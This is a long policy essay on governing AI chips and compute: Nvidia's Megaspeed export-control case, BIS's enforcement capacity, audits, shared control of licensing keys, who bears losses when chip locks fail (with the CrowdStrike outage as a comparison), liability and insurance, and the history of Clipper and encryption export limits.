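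Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, but didn't say how many it found there. A gap in the records doesn't prove that chips were diverted, and the extra visits may have closed it. Outsiders can't tell whether they did, because their only source is Nvidia, which sold the chips.

Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed is just as hard to assess. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to the government's statement. But Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months. Malaysian trade records for November 2025 alone show at least 17,544 Blackwell processors, worth about $787 million, according to Business Today. Nvidia says the Commerce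 Department gave permission. If so, the regulator allowed the sales while its own investigation was open; otherwise, the list failed to stop them.

The Megaspeed investigation also raised doubts about the regulator's independence. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials in June, before the Justice Department took the lead.

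Late that summer Teter called Jeffrey Kessler, the official who oversees BIS, to ask about the case, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. In the following weeks, these sources say, BIS staff had to send all requests to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first, a restriction that applied to no other company. BIS says it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book", and the sources say Kessler told staff to do the same. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* cautions that the sequence of events doesn't establish that Nvidia's contact caused the case's transfer to the Justice Department or won the company favourable treatment.

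The transfer mattered because a criminal case needs much stronger proof than a trade restriction. BIS can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence, if it has reasonable cause to believe the company threatens American security. Other agencies reportedly proposed listing Megaspeed, but the Commerce Department didn't act, according to International Business Times UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm*. The government blacklisted Megaspeed only in late November 2026, according to Thomas, in *Jensen Huang Said Nvidia's Blackwell Racks Were Too Big to Smuggle*. That was about 17 months after the site visit. The delay gave a smuggler more time if the suspicions are right, and left Megaspeed with no formal decision to contest if they are wrong.

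All of this could be true even if Nvidia acted in good faith. Dan Traficonte, a specialist in US–China technology competition, told CBS News that Nvidia might have done everything it could while Megaspeed or another customer still got away with diverting chips. An honest seller whose records are incomplete still needs an outside check, almost as much as a dishonest seller does.

### Cloud providers and AI developers

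A cloud provider can see where its chips are and how customers use them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that providers already record chip-hours, power draw and network traffic for billing and fraud detection. In tests, software using such signals identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

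Each provider sees only its own part of a customer's computing. If a covered Chinese company rents 400 H100s from each of two unconnected providers, each provider supplies about 6.3 million units of processing performance, roughly half the November rule's threshold of 12 million, and sees nothing unusual. Together they supply 12.6 million, which exceeds the threshold. A regulator could combine the records, but rival providers have little reason to share customer lists.

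A tenant renting 400 chips at $2 per chip per hour pays about $7 million a year. A small provider that reports a suspicious tenant of this size may lose much of its income, while a large provider can afford to lose the tenant and employ people to investigate. Strict duties on providers may therefore favour the biggest cloud companies, even when smaller ones are equally honest.

AI developers face a similar choice between losing income and risking blame. They can read the requests on their own service, but they can't see what someone does with downloaded weights. They write the rules, apply them and decide most appeals. A blocked user can switch to another company, which gives developers some reason to be careful. A government can overrule developers, as the American order against Fable 5 did, but that order also cut off people whose use nobody had questioned.

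### Can BIS handle the alerts?

BIS is small for an agency that licenses exports of machine tools, aircraft parts and many other goods as well as chips. Congress gave it about $235 million for the 2026 financial year, up from $191 million the year before, and it has roughly 500 to 600 staff. In 2023 it handled about 38,000 licence applications. In 2024 its one export control officer in South-East Asia covered the whole region.

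The government is supposed to decide a licence application within 90 days, but Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands were stuck because of turmoil at the agency that handles them. The November rule adds to the agency's work by requiring new licences and reports.

Ten more staff, the number CBO assumed for the Chip Security Act, would be enough for a small tracked fleet. One full-time employee works about 1,800 hours a year, so ten provide 18,000. Suppose 20 data centres a month raise an alarm that needs investigation, and each takes 20 hours of calls, record checks and letters to foreign officials. That comes to

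20 × 12 × 20 = 4,800 hours a year,

which is less than three people's work. If tracking expanded until 200 sites a month raised alarms, the same work would take 48,000 hours, or about 27 people. CBO's ten would also have other duties.

BIS would then need someone else to sort the alarms first. Nvidia is the obvious candidate, but using it would return the decision to the seller. BIS could reduce this risk by rechecking a random sample of the alarms Nvidia closed. If Nvidia closed 1,500 alarms in a year and BIS reinvestigated 100 of them, the work would take about 2,000 hours, or slightly more than one person works in a year. If Nvidia had wrongly closed 5 per cent, BIS would have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ chance, or over 99 per cent, of finding at least one of these errors. For the checks to work, BIS would have to choose the sample itself and get evidence from someone other than Nvidia.

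Insiders could supply some of that evidence. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines resulting from their information. An employee could earn $10 million to $30 million from a $100 million fine, so a company would find it expensive to buy that employee's silence. BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days, so the scheme would add to its workload.

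The Commerce and Justice departments say they have charged seventeen people in six smuggling investigations, and that penalties across export control cases are eighteen times higher than under the Biden administration. These figures show more punishment, but they don't measure what share of smugglers BIS catches or how many lawful exporters wait too long for an answer.

Hiring more staff won't resolve a conflict of interest among the leaders who set export policy. In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow H200 chip sales to China and that the government would take 25 per cent of the proceeds. A government that earns money from a sale has a reason to approve it. It can also tighten a licence to gain leverage in an unrelated trade dispute, and the foreign buyers affected can't vote it out of office.

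Congress can overrule BIS by changing the law, and it can question the people in charge. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, if he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of advanced chip exports (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*). Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, asked whether companies could hold such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, alleged that the Commerce Department had cleared Nvidia's exports instead of enforcing the law.

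Courts offer limited protection against decisions by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The export control statute exempts most of these decisions from the usual judicial review of federal agencies, although a company can still argue that BIS exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. A Malaysian data centre operator whose only complaint is that BIS misjudged the evidence will probably have to persuade BIS itself.

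### Auditors and who pays them

Independent auditors could check a company's records without waiting for an overstretched agency. Illinois's SB 315 provides for yearly independent audits of AI developers from 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a state register of auditors. The White House accord of September 2026 also promises outside audits, but nobody can enforce it in court. These measures are mainly about AI models, and none of them assigns anyone to check Nvidia's count of its chips.

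A company that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace it. Suppose an auditor expects $10 million in fees from a client over five years, and a critical report carries a 50 per cent chance of losing the client. Publishing that report would cost the auditor $5 million on average. Softening it, with a 5 per cent chance of exposure and a $50 million penalty, would cost an average of only $2.5 million. The regulator could make these costs equal by doubling either the penalty or the chance of exposure, or it could remove the client's power to dismiss the auditor.

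An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that such changes work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied private auditors who measured factories' pollution. The factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For about half of the factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and sent other inspectors to repeat some measurements. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

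Audits of AI models are harder to repeat than pollution audits, because two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model is dangerous, while two instruments in the same chimney should give the same reading. Random assignment and repeat checks would probably suit audits of chip locations well, because a second auditor can visit the same building and count the same serial numbers. A register like California's would help whoever assigns the auditors, but it would do little about the conflict of interest if companies could still pick the most lenient auditor on it.

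The European Commission has more direct powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it, and require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

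The Commission chooses the experts, so they don't depend on the developer for their next contract. But the Commission still relies on the developer for some basic facts. Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check a developer's claim about how much computing it used for training. The experts can't investigate a training run that the developer never disclosed.

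### International control of keys

An international body could hold the keys for run licences or remote disablement, so that no single government could stop another country's chips. Cryptographers can divide a signing key among several holders so that only a certain number of them together can produce a valid signature. With *n* holders, of whom any *k* can sign,

holders needed to act = *k*

holders needed to block = *n* − *k* + 1.

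If an action requires signatures from any three of five parties, blocking it takes three refusals. If it requires all five signatures, any one party can block it.

An order to disable chips should need many signatures, because the main danger to owners is a wrongful order. A run licence should need fewer, because a missing renewal can stop lawful chips. Suppose five parties can sign, and each is independently unavailable 5 per cent of the time. A renewal that needs all five signatures would fail on about 23 per cent of attempts, while one that needs any three would fail on about 0.1 per cent. But with the lower threshold, three friendly governments could renew licences for chips that the other two believed were smuggled.

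To share control, the holders would have to generate a divided key jointly rather than split an existing one, because anyone who had once held the whole key could have kept a copy. They would also need joint control over firmware updates, or the manufacturer could issue new firmware that ignored the licences. Inspectors would have to check finished chips and factories in every member state, including the factories that make Huawei's processors. Ansari finds that the hardware most useful for a treaty is also the least developed, and cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop it and another 4 years to deploy it widely.

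Governments have strong reasons to refuse shared control. The United States would give up a power it now holds alone through Nvidia, and China would give foreigners a say over machines in its economy and perhaps its armed forces. Each would probably demand a veto, which would protect its own chips if it applied to disablement orders but would let it stop everyone else's if it applied to renewals.

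A body that only inspects would be easier to accept. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear material and reports what it finds, but it can't switch off a reactor. Ansari recommends a similar standard for chips, which would require the hardware to reveal tampering but not to resist every attack. The weakness of an inspection-only body is enforcement. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can block action there. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty a few weeks later.

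### Appeals, statistics and expiry dates

A proper appeal is most needed where private companies operate the controls. Legal 500 warns that a supplier can cut off a customer without any public notice or entry on a government list. A company on the Entity List at least knows it is listed and can ask a committee of several departments to remove it, although removal requires a unanimous vote and listing only a majority. Nvidia could give rejected customers written reasons and let someone outside the company review the decision within two weeks. If the reasons depended on secret intelligence, a lawyer with security clearance could examine them on the customer's behalf.

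Published statistics would help outsiders judge any of the operators. Nvidia's figure of 100,000 tracked chips would be easier to interpret alongside the number of chips it has sold abroad. A useful report would also give, for each country, the number of alarms, how many were false, how long investigations took and how many appeals succeeded. An operator that reports 1,000 alarms and no successful appeals may be very accurate, or may have an appeal process that nobody can use. Auditors should therefore check some of the closed cases as well as the totals.

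Splitting a key among several parties matters only for operators that can stop or slow a chip. A chip maker, its regulator and an independent body could each hold a share. All three would be needed to order a chip disabled, while any two could renew a licence. Nvidia alone could then not stop a lawful laboratory's chips by refusing to renew their licence. Cloud providers and AI developers can cut off a customer without a special key, so advance notice and a quick appeal matter more in their case.

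Expiry dates would make each operator justify its powers again. A customer ban could lapse after a year unless the supplier renewed it with fresh evidence, and the legal authority for a control could lapse after five years unless the legislature voted to keep it. Short expiry dates suit powers to stop chips better than a register of chip owners, because a future treaty would need an unbroken ownership record.

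## Who pays when a control fails?

Even an operator with honest auditors and a fair appeal process will make mistakes. A failure often does great harm to people who had no say in the matter and little to the company or agency that could have prevented it.

When a control fails to stop a forbidden use, the public bears the harm, but the chipmaker keeps the money from the sale. When a control blocks a legitimate user, that user loses time or income, and so does anyone waiting for their work. The operator may even prefer this mistake, because a wrongly blocked customer attracts less attention than a missed attack.

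A third failure is an outage of the servers that verify locations, issue licences or confirm identities. It can affect every customer at once, including those who have never triggered an alarm. The operator decides how much to spend on backup servers, but its customers bear most of the lost income if it spends too little.

An outsider may also take over the control by stealing a privileged key. Lawful owners then lose the use of their machines and usually have no court that can reach the thief. Finally, the operator may abuse the control and gain from the failure, for example by cutting off a customer that has ordered from a rival or by stopping a country's chips during a trade dispute.

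Operators have some reasons to be careful. A seller can be fined for illegal exports, and a cloud provider that wrongly ejects a tenant loses the rent. But neither loss rises with the harm to the tenant's users.

### A fleet of 100,000 chips

A control's response to an alarm can matter more than how often it raises one. If an operator checks 100,000 chips once a month and 0.1 per cent of the checks produce a false alarm, there will be 100 false alarms a month.

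If an alarm only starts an inquiry, the main cost is staff time. At five hours a case and $80 an hour, 100 cases cost $40,000 a month. If an alarm locks the chip until someone clears it, the owner also loses rental income. At $2.50 an hour, a realistic price for an H100, a chip earns $60 a day. If clearing a case takes three days, owners lose

100 × $60 × 3 = $18,000 a month.

The loss could be several times larger, because data centres usually install these chips in servers of eight. If one locked chip disables the whole server, the loss rises to $144,000 a month. A training run spread over thousands of chips may also have to stop and restart from its last saved copy.

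Now suppose a faulty update locks the whole fleet for a day:

100,000 × $2.50 × 24 = $6 million.

That equals almost 28 years of losses from single-chip locks at $18,000 a month. If the yearly chance of such a day is above 3.6 per cent, that risk accounts for more of the expected loss than all the individual false alarms combined. A buyer who asks only about the false alarm rate would miss the larger risk.

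The $6 million is only the rent. If each dollar of rent normally gives the tenants' own users $4 of benefit beyond what they pay, those users lose another $24 million that day. Most of them have no contract with the operator and may not know it exists.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The best-measured failure of this type involved ordinary computers. The American security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a centrally updated program that looks for attacks from inside the kernel, the most privileged part of Windows. On 19 July 2024 the company sent customers a new file of detection settings that referred to 21 values, but the program on their machines supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it read outside the memory it was allowed to use, which crashed Windows.

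CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then many machines were crashing each time they started, so they couldn't download the correction and technicians had to repair them by hand. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* reports that the outage affected more than 8.5 million computers, 97 per cent of which were working again by 24 July. If the fleet of AI chips recovered at a steady rate over the same five days, the average chip would be down for two and a half days, and the lost rent would be $15 million instead of $6 million.

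Customers had little chance to protect themselves. Delta Air Lines says it had not enabled automatic updates, but CrowdStrike forced this one through (ITPro, *CrowdStrike prepares for battle as Delta given go-ahead for outage lawsuit*). Delta also complains that CrowdStrike sent the file without "staged deployments" (CRN, *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*). A staged deployment sends an update to a few machines first and to the rest only if those keep working.

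The industry has been slow to learn from the CrowdStrike outage. In November 2025 a small change at the internet company Cloudflare made a settings file for its security system larger than expected. The file spread across the network and caused crashes, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*. Both companies distributed a data file widely without the caution they would probably have applied to new program code.

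The usual estimate of losses from the CrowdStrike outage, $5.4 billion, comes from the insurance analysts Parametrix. It covers only the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, and excludes Microsoft, so the worldwide loss was higher. Parametrix expected insurance to cover 10 to 20 per cent of the $5.4 billion. The companies would bear the rest, at least $4.3 billion, unless they could recover it from CrowdStrike.

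The outage is a good guide to what could happen if a chipmaker put a lock in firmware and updated it centrally. It is much less relevant to location checks that can't stop a chip, because a faulty update to those would mostly cause missing reports.

### Who paid for the outage

Delta, which sued CrowdStrike in Georgia, says it lost about $500 million and cancelled more than 7,000 flights because of the CrowdStrike outage, according to *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax. Gizmodo reports that CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the court to reject the claim or limit damages to the "single-digit millions of dollars". Damages of that size would be at most about 2 per cent of Delta's stated loss.

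The lawyer's confidence probably rests on the contract. Most security companies' contracts exclude or cap such damages, an expert told the trade magazine Security Management, so a customer can win in court and still recover less than it spent on lawyers. Delta is trying to get past the cap by alleging gross negligence and computer trespass. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case continue, according to Newsmax. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. The two sides were still gathering evidence when CrowdStrike (2026) published its accounts for the three months to April.

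CrowdStrike blames Delta's slow recovery on the airline's outdated systems and says Delta refused help. If that is right, CrowdStrike shouldn't have to pay the whole $500 million. A chip owner who sued over a lock could likewise be blamed for having no backup.

Passengers have done worse than Delta. A Texas court dismissed their lawsuit against CrowdStrike in June 2025, and an appeals court upheld the decision in May 2026. According to CrowdStrike, the Texas court ruled that a federal law, the Airline Deregulation Act, overrides state-law claims related to airline services. One passenger has since asked the US Supreme Court to take the case, Curley (2026) reported in September in *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*. The ruling depends on a law about airlines, so it wouldn't stop a hospital patient from suing a chipmaker. Passengers can still pursue some claims against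 Delta, according to *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026).

CrowdStrike's costs look small beside its customers' losses. In the three months to April 2026, it recorded $18.1 million in expenses related to the outage, after expected insurance payments. It described its settlement offers to customers as "immaterial", though an amount that is immaterial in a large company's accounts can still be worth millions to a customer. It said insurance would cover the offers entirely.

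The outage has so far hurt CrowdStrike more in the stock market than in court. Its shares fell 32 per cent in 11 days, erasing $25 billion of market value. None of that money went to the victims, and the share price later recovered. In early 2026 the company bought back shares at an average of about $366, above the price of about $343 just before the outage. Shareholders sued over what the company had said about its testing, but a judge dismissed their case in January 2026.

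### Liability for a wrongful chip shutdown

A neocloud whose chips locked by mistake would probably have a contract like Delta's. Courts usually enforce damage caps between businesses, though many American states make an exception for gross negligence or deliberate harm. Suing outside the contract would rarely help, because American courts generally don't allow product liability claims when a defective product causes only lost income and doesn't injure anyone or damage other property. The $6 million of lost rent in the fleet example is that type of loss.

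European law offers more to individuals. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software as well as hardware and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injury, damage to private property or loss of private data without proving that the maker was careless. A patient who was injured because a hospital's chips locked might have a claim against the maker, but a data centre that lost rent would not. The maker has a defence if the defect resulted from obeying legal requirements. That defence would be weak if the law required only some method of tracking and the maker chose one that could also lock the chips.

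Cloud customers usually get a credit on their bill when the service fails. Amazon's standard terms for rented servers give a credit of 30 per cent of the monthly charge when availability falls to between 95 and 99 per cent. A customer who was offline throughout the 15-hour outage of Amazon's cloud service in October 2025 would have had about 98 per cent availability that month. If the customer were renting one chip at $2.50 an hour, the monthly bill would be $1,860 and the credit $558. That is well above the $37.50 charged for the missing hours, but it might not come close to covering the customer's lost business. The terms exclude causes outside the provider's reasonable control, which might include a lock imposed by a chipmaker or a government.

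Governments have the strongest protection. The US Federal Tort Claims Act allows some lawsuits for negligence by federal employees, but it exempts decisions that involve policy judgement and injuries that happen abroad. If BIS wrongly ordered a Malaysian owner's chips shut down, the owner's lawsuit would probably fail on both grounds. American emergency powers law, which presidents use for sanctions, also protects companies that follow an order in good faith. If the government ordered the shutdown under that law, the owner might be unable to recover damages from either the agency or the company that carried out the order.

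Regulators elsewhere have similar protection. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is generally immune from damages unless it acted in bad faith or breached human rights. EU institutions have to pay only for a "sufficiently serious" breach of the law. Under that standard, the French company Schneider Electric claimed more than €1.6 billion after the European Commission unlawfully blocked its purchase of Legrand, but it recovered only some procedural costs. People who lose access because the Commission wrongly orders an AI model off the market would have to meet the same standard to get damages.

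Defenders of these immunities usually argue that officials who feared lawsuits would hesitate to act in an emergency, and that taxpayers would pay any damages anyway. This argument is reasonable for a brief precaution such as the suspension of Fable 5, but less convincing when a shutdown lasts months and most of the owners are foreigners with no vote.

### What insurance covers

Cyber insurance often covers income lost through a supplier's technical failure, but many policies pay only after a waiting period, commonly 8 to 12 hours. A policy that excluded the first 12 hours would cover at most half of the $6 million lost in a day. Policies also commonly exclude shutdowns ordered by a government, and since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude some state-backed attacks. An owner could therefore be covered for a faulty update but not for an abusive order or an attack by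 a foreign intelligence agency.

Even a large policy can lead to a long dispute. United Airlines had to bear the first $50 million of its losses from the CrowdStrike outage. One layer of insurance covered the next $45 million and a second covered the $10 million after that, with the insurer Homesite responsible for $5 million of the second layer. View from the Wing's *United Wants Insurance To Reimburse Miles And Vouchers From CrowdStrike Outage* explains the disagreement with a hypothetical loss of $105 million, of which CrowdStrike repays $20 million. Homesite would say that United lost only $85 million, which is less than the $95 million at which its layer starts. United would count the $20 million towards the $50 million it had to bear and claim the full amount.

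United says the other seven insurers paid, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). Homesite says third parties have already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. The two companies were suing each other two years after the outage. A large airline can wait that long for $5 million, but a small neocloud with loan payments due might not survive a much shorter delay.

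Insurers also have trouble with failures that affect everyone at once. Suppose 100 data centres with 1,000 chips each have a 5 per cent yearly chance of losing a day's rent, which is $60,000 per data centre. Their combined expected loss is $300,000 a year. If the failures are independent, there is about a 99 per cent chance that no more than ten data centres fail in a year, so an insurer needs roughly $600,000 to pay the claims. If a shared update makes them all fail together, the expected loss is the same, but the insurer needs $6 million ready for a single day. It will charge more for that cover or limit how much it sells.

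### Failing open or failing closed

A control fails open if the chip keeps running when a check can't be completed, and fails closed if the chip stops. A location check can do either. A run licence has to fail closed eventually, or a smuggler could defeat it by unplugging the network cable.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a chip that fails closed, meaning it stops working if its licence isn't renewed. Thousands of small circuits would each disable an essential part of the chip once the usage allowance in its last licence ran out. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100's area. To keep using the chip without a new licence, a smuggler would have to disable most of them without damaging it.

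Petrie warns that if someone destroyed every copy of the keys that sign licences, the chips would stop permanently. Replacing 100,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $3 billion. He recommends keeping backup keys in several places and making licences last long enough, perhaps days, to outlast a broken connection. But the allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a data centre that had a power cut while the licence service was down would have to wait for the service to return, even if its last licence had days left.

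The cost of failing closed depends heavily on how many of the affected chips are lawful. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 chips have been smuggled and the licence service goes down for a week. If every chip stops, lawful owners lose

99,000 × $60 × 7 = about $41.6 million.

If every chip keeps running, the smugglers get $420,000 worth of computing. Stopping them all is worthwhile only if a week of smuggled computing does at least $41.6 million of harm, or about $42,000 per smuggled chip. The harm could be that large if the smuggled chips were all working on a dangerous weapon, but that's unlikely if they were working on an ordinary commercial model.

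The calculation changes if smugglers can cause the outage or make it last indefinitely. One compromise is to treat a widespread outage differently from a local one. If thousands of chips in several countries lose contact with the checking service at the same time, the service is probably at fault, and the chips could keep running for a fixed period. If one data centre loses contact while others nearby stay connected, an inspector could visit before anyone locks its chips.

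When the servers running a classifier that screens a model's requests fail, the developer can block all requests, let them through unchecked or send them to a weaker model. Anthropic uses a weaker model for requests that Fable 5's classifiers block. This is often the best option, because an attacker gains little from the weaker model. A chip whose control fails could similarly slow down instead of stopping, though a slower chip might still be useless to a hospital that needs results within seconds.

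### What each remedy does to incentives

Liability caps can make a worthwhile precaution unprofitable for the operator. Suppose a fleet has a 5 per cent chance each year of receiving an update that locks every chip for a day, causing $6 million in losses. The expected loss is $300,000 a year. Sending each update to 1 per cent of the chips first would limit the damage to $60,000, reducing the expected loss to $3,000 a year. This staging would be worth doing if it cost $200,000 a year, because it would prevent $297,000 in expected losses. But if the operator's contracts capped its total liability at $500,000, staging would save the operator only about $22,000 a year, far less than the $200,000 cost.

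Strict liability would make the operator pay for a wrongful lock whether or not it was careless. If that liability had no cap, staging would save the operator more than it cost. A fixed payment of $60 per chip per day would also let owners claim without a long lawsuit, though it wouldn't compensate their tenants' users. But an operator might leave suspicious chips running to avoid paying. If a wrongful lock cost it $180 and missing a smuggled chip cost it nothing, it would have no financial reason to lock any chip, however strong the evidence. A $180 penalty for each smuggled chip it missed would make locking worthwhile once smuggling was more likely than not, and a larger penalty would justify locking at a lower probability.

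A compensation fund would pay victims even when nobody was at fault or the operator had gone bankrupt. In the fleet example, expected losses are $216,000 a year from single-chip locks and $300,000 from faulty updates, which an annual levy of about $5.16 per chip would cover. But one bad day would use up almost 12 years of levies, so the fund would need insurance or a government guarantee from the start. The United States has a similar fund for vaccine injuries, paid for by a small tax on each dose. That fund helped keep manufacturers in the market by protecting them from most lawsuits. However, a flat levy gives a careless company no reason to improve. Charging more to operators with a poor record would restore some of the incentive to be careful.

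Staged updates prevent losses instead of moving them to someone else, so a regulator could require them. The operator could also be the first to suffer from a mistake if it tested each update on its own chips before sending it to others. The main drawback is that the last chips to receive a repair stay exposed for longer when attackers are already using a flaw. The rule would therefore need an emergency exception and a record of how often the operator used it.

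Keeping chips running during an outage protects their owners but weakens the pressure on the operator to restore the service. Customers whose machines still work have little reason to complain, and the public doesn't notice that it has lost protection. A regulator could fine the operator for long outages or require it to disclose them publicly.

None of this would restrain a government that is immune from lawsuits, unless the legislature also made the agency pay for its own mistakes. If BIS had to pay $60 a day for each chip it wrongly locked, locking 1,000 chips for 30 days would cost it $1.8 million. That is less than 1 per cent of its yearly budget, so it would be unlikely to deter the agency from acting in an emergency, but it would give officials a reason to correct the mistake quickly.

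## What did controls on encryption and wiretapping cost?

Governments built controls into communications equipment long before AI chips. In the 1990s the United States tried to keep spare keys to encrypted telephone calls, limited the strength of the encryption its companies could export, and made telephone companies design their networks so that police could tap them. Both sides of the chip debate cite these cases. After thirty years, the costs of these controls are easier to judge than those of a new one, but much of the benefit remains secret.

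Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Each extra bit (binary digit) in the key doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a $1,000 device that encrypted calls on an ordinary telephone. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative called the Clipper chip. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented the chip as a voluntary way for Americans to protect their calls while police with a court order could still listen.

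Clipper relied on key escrow, in which someone other than the user holds a copy of the key. Each chip was made with its own permanent key. For every call, the two telephones agreed on a new session key to encrypt the conversation. The chip encrypted a copy of the session key with its permanent key and sent this copy over the line with its serial number. An investigator who had recorded the call could use the serial number to request the chip's permanent key, then decrypt the session key and, with it, the conversation.

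Two government bodies each held half of every permanent key. The White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) named them as the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a division of the Treasury. To rebuild a key, an investigator compared the halves bit by bit, writing 1 where they differed and 0 where they matched. If NIST held 1011 and the Treasury held 0110, the key was 1101. Either half alone revealed nothing about the key, because every possible key was still equally likely.

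Splitting the keys didn't remove all the danger. FBI director William Sessions (1993) acknowledged in a briefing for the National Security Council that the list of chip keys would give access to every device secured by Clipper. If the government lost the list, lawful investigators would be locked out, and if someone stole it, the thief could listen to calls. A single workstation also handled the complete keys before they were split, so the scheme depended on nobody keeping a copy of them.

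Another flaw in Clipper made the front page of the New York Times. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found that the check meant to make each device send a usable copy of the session key was too weak. A user could use Clipper's strong encryption to communicate with unmodified devices while leaving investigators with a useless copy of the key. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that the NSA had given him the test hardware and agreed that he could publish his findings.

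The government replied in NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that the technique exposed nobody's conversations and took about 28 minutes, which was too long for telephone calls. It added that anyone avoiding the police would probably just use a device without escrow. This was a fair defence of the chip, but it damaged the case for the policy because the government had conceded that the people the police most wanted to hear could easily avoid escrow.

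Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without the flaw. By the 1990s software could encrypt messages at almost no extra cost, while Clipper required special hardware. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that AT&T had sold only 10,000 to 15,000 secure telephone devices by early 1996, some of them without a Clipper chip. According to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, the government was the only major customer and left most of its units unopened in storage for over ten years. The FBI had planned to buy 9,000 for about $9 million. If it did, the government spent more than $4.5 million on devices that went unused for at least a decade.

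People who never bought a Clipper telephone also lost an option, because AT&T had recalled its original model, which used standard encryption without escrow. How much they lost depends on what escrowed encryption is compared with. The National Research Council judged that it would protect people better than the unencrypted calls most of them were making, but less well than encryption without escrow. Officials tended to compare it with unencrypted calls, while their critics tended to compare it with encryption without escrow.

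Clipper was defunct by 1996. Too few people had used it to show whether two agencies could have kept millions of keys safe.

### Export limits on encryption

The government had more power over exports. American law classed encryption with weapons, so companies needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad, and the NSA advised on applications. In a 1994 statement, the White House defended the limits as a way to preserve foreign intelligence and keep the best encryption from terrorists and drug dealers. Commercial products for export could generally use keys of no more than 40 bits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, although some banks and American-controlled subsidiaries could get stronger ones.

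A computer that tries a million keys a second can test every 40-bit key in

2⁴⁰ ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 1.1 million seconds, or about 13 days.

A 56-bit key would take the same computer 65,536 times as long, about 2,300 years. But in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, used a purpose-built machine to find a 56-bit key in less than three days. The government began to allow general exports of 56-bit encryption that year.

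The rule also weakened security inside the United States, where people could legally use any encryption they liked. Netscape, the leading browser company, made a domestic version with 128-bit keys and an international version that disclosed 88 of those bits, leaving 40 secret. The domestic version was so much trouble to get that most Americans ended up with the weaker one. This effect was partly intended. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that the administration used export controls to influence what was available at home, because most companies didn't want to make two products.

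After Clipper, officials used the same pressure to promote escrow under a new name, "key recovery". From late 1996 a company could export 56-bit encryption if it promised to develop a recovery system within two years. The government dropped that condition in 1998. In January 2000 it let companies export encryption of any strength to most customers after a technical review, except in seven countries it accused of supporting terrorism.

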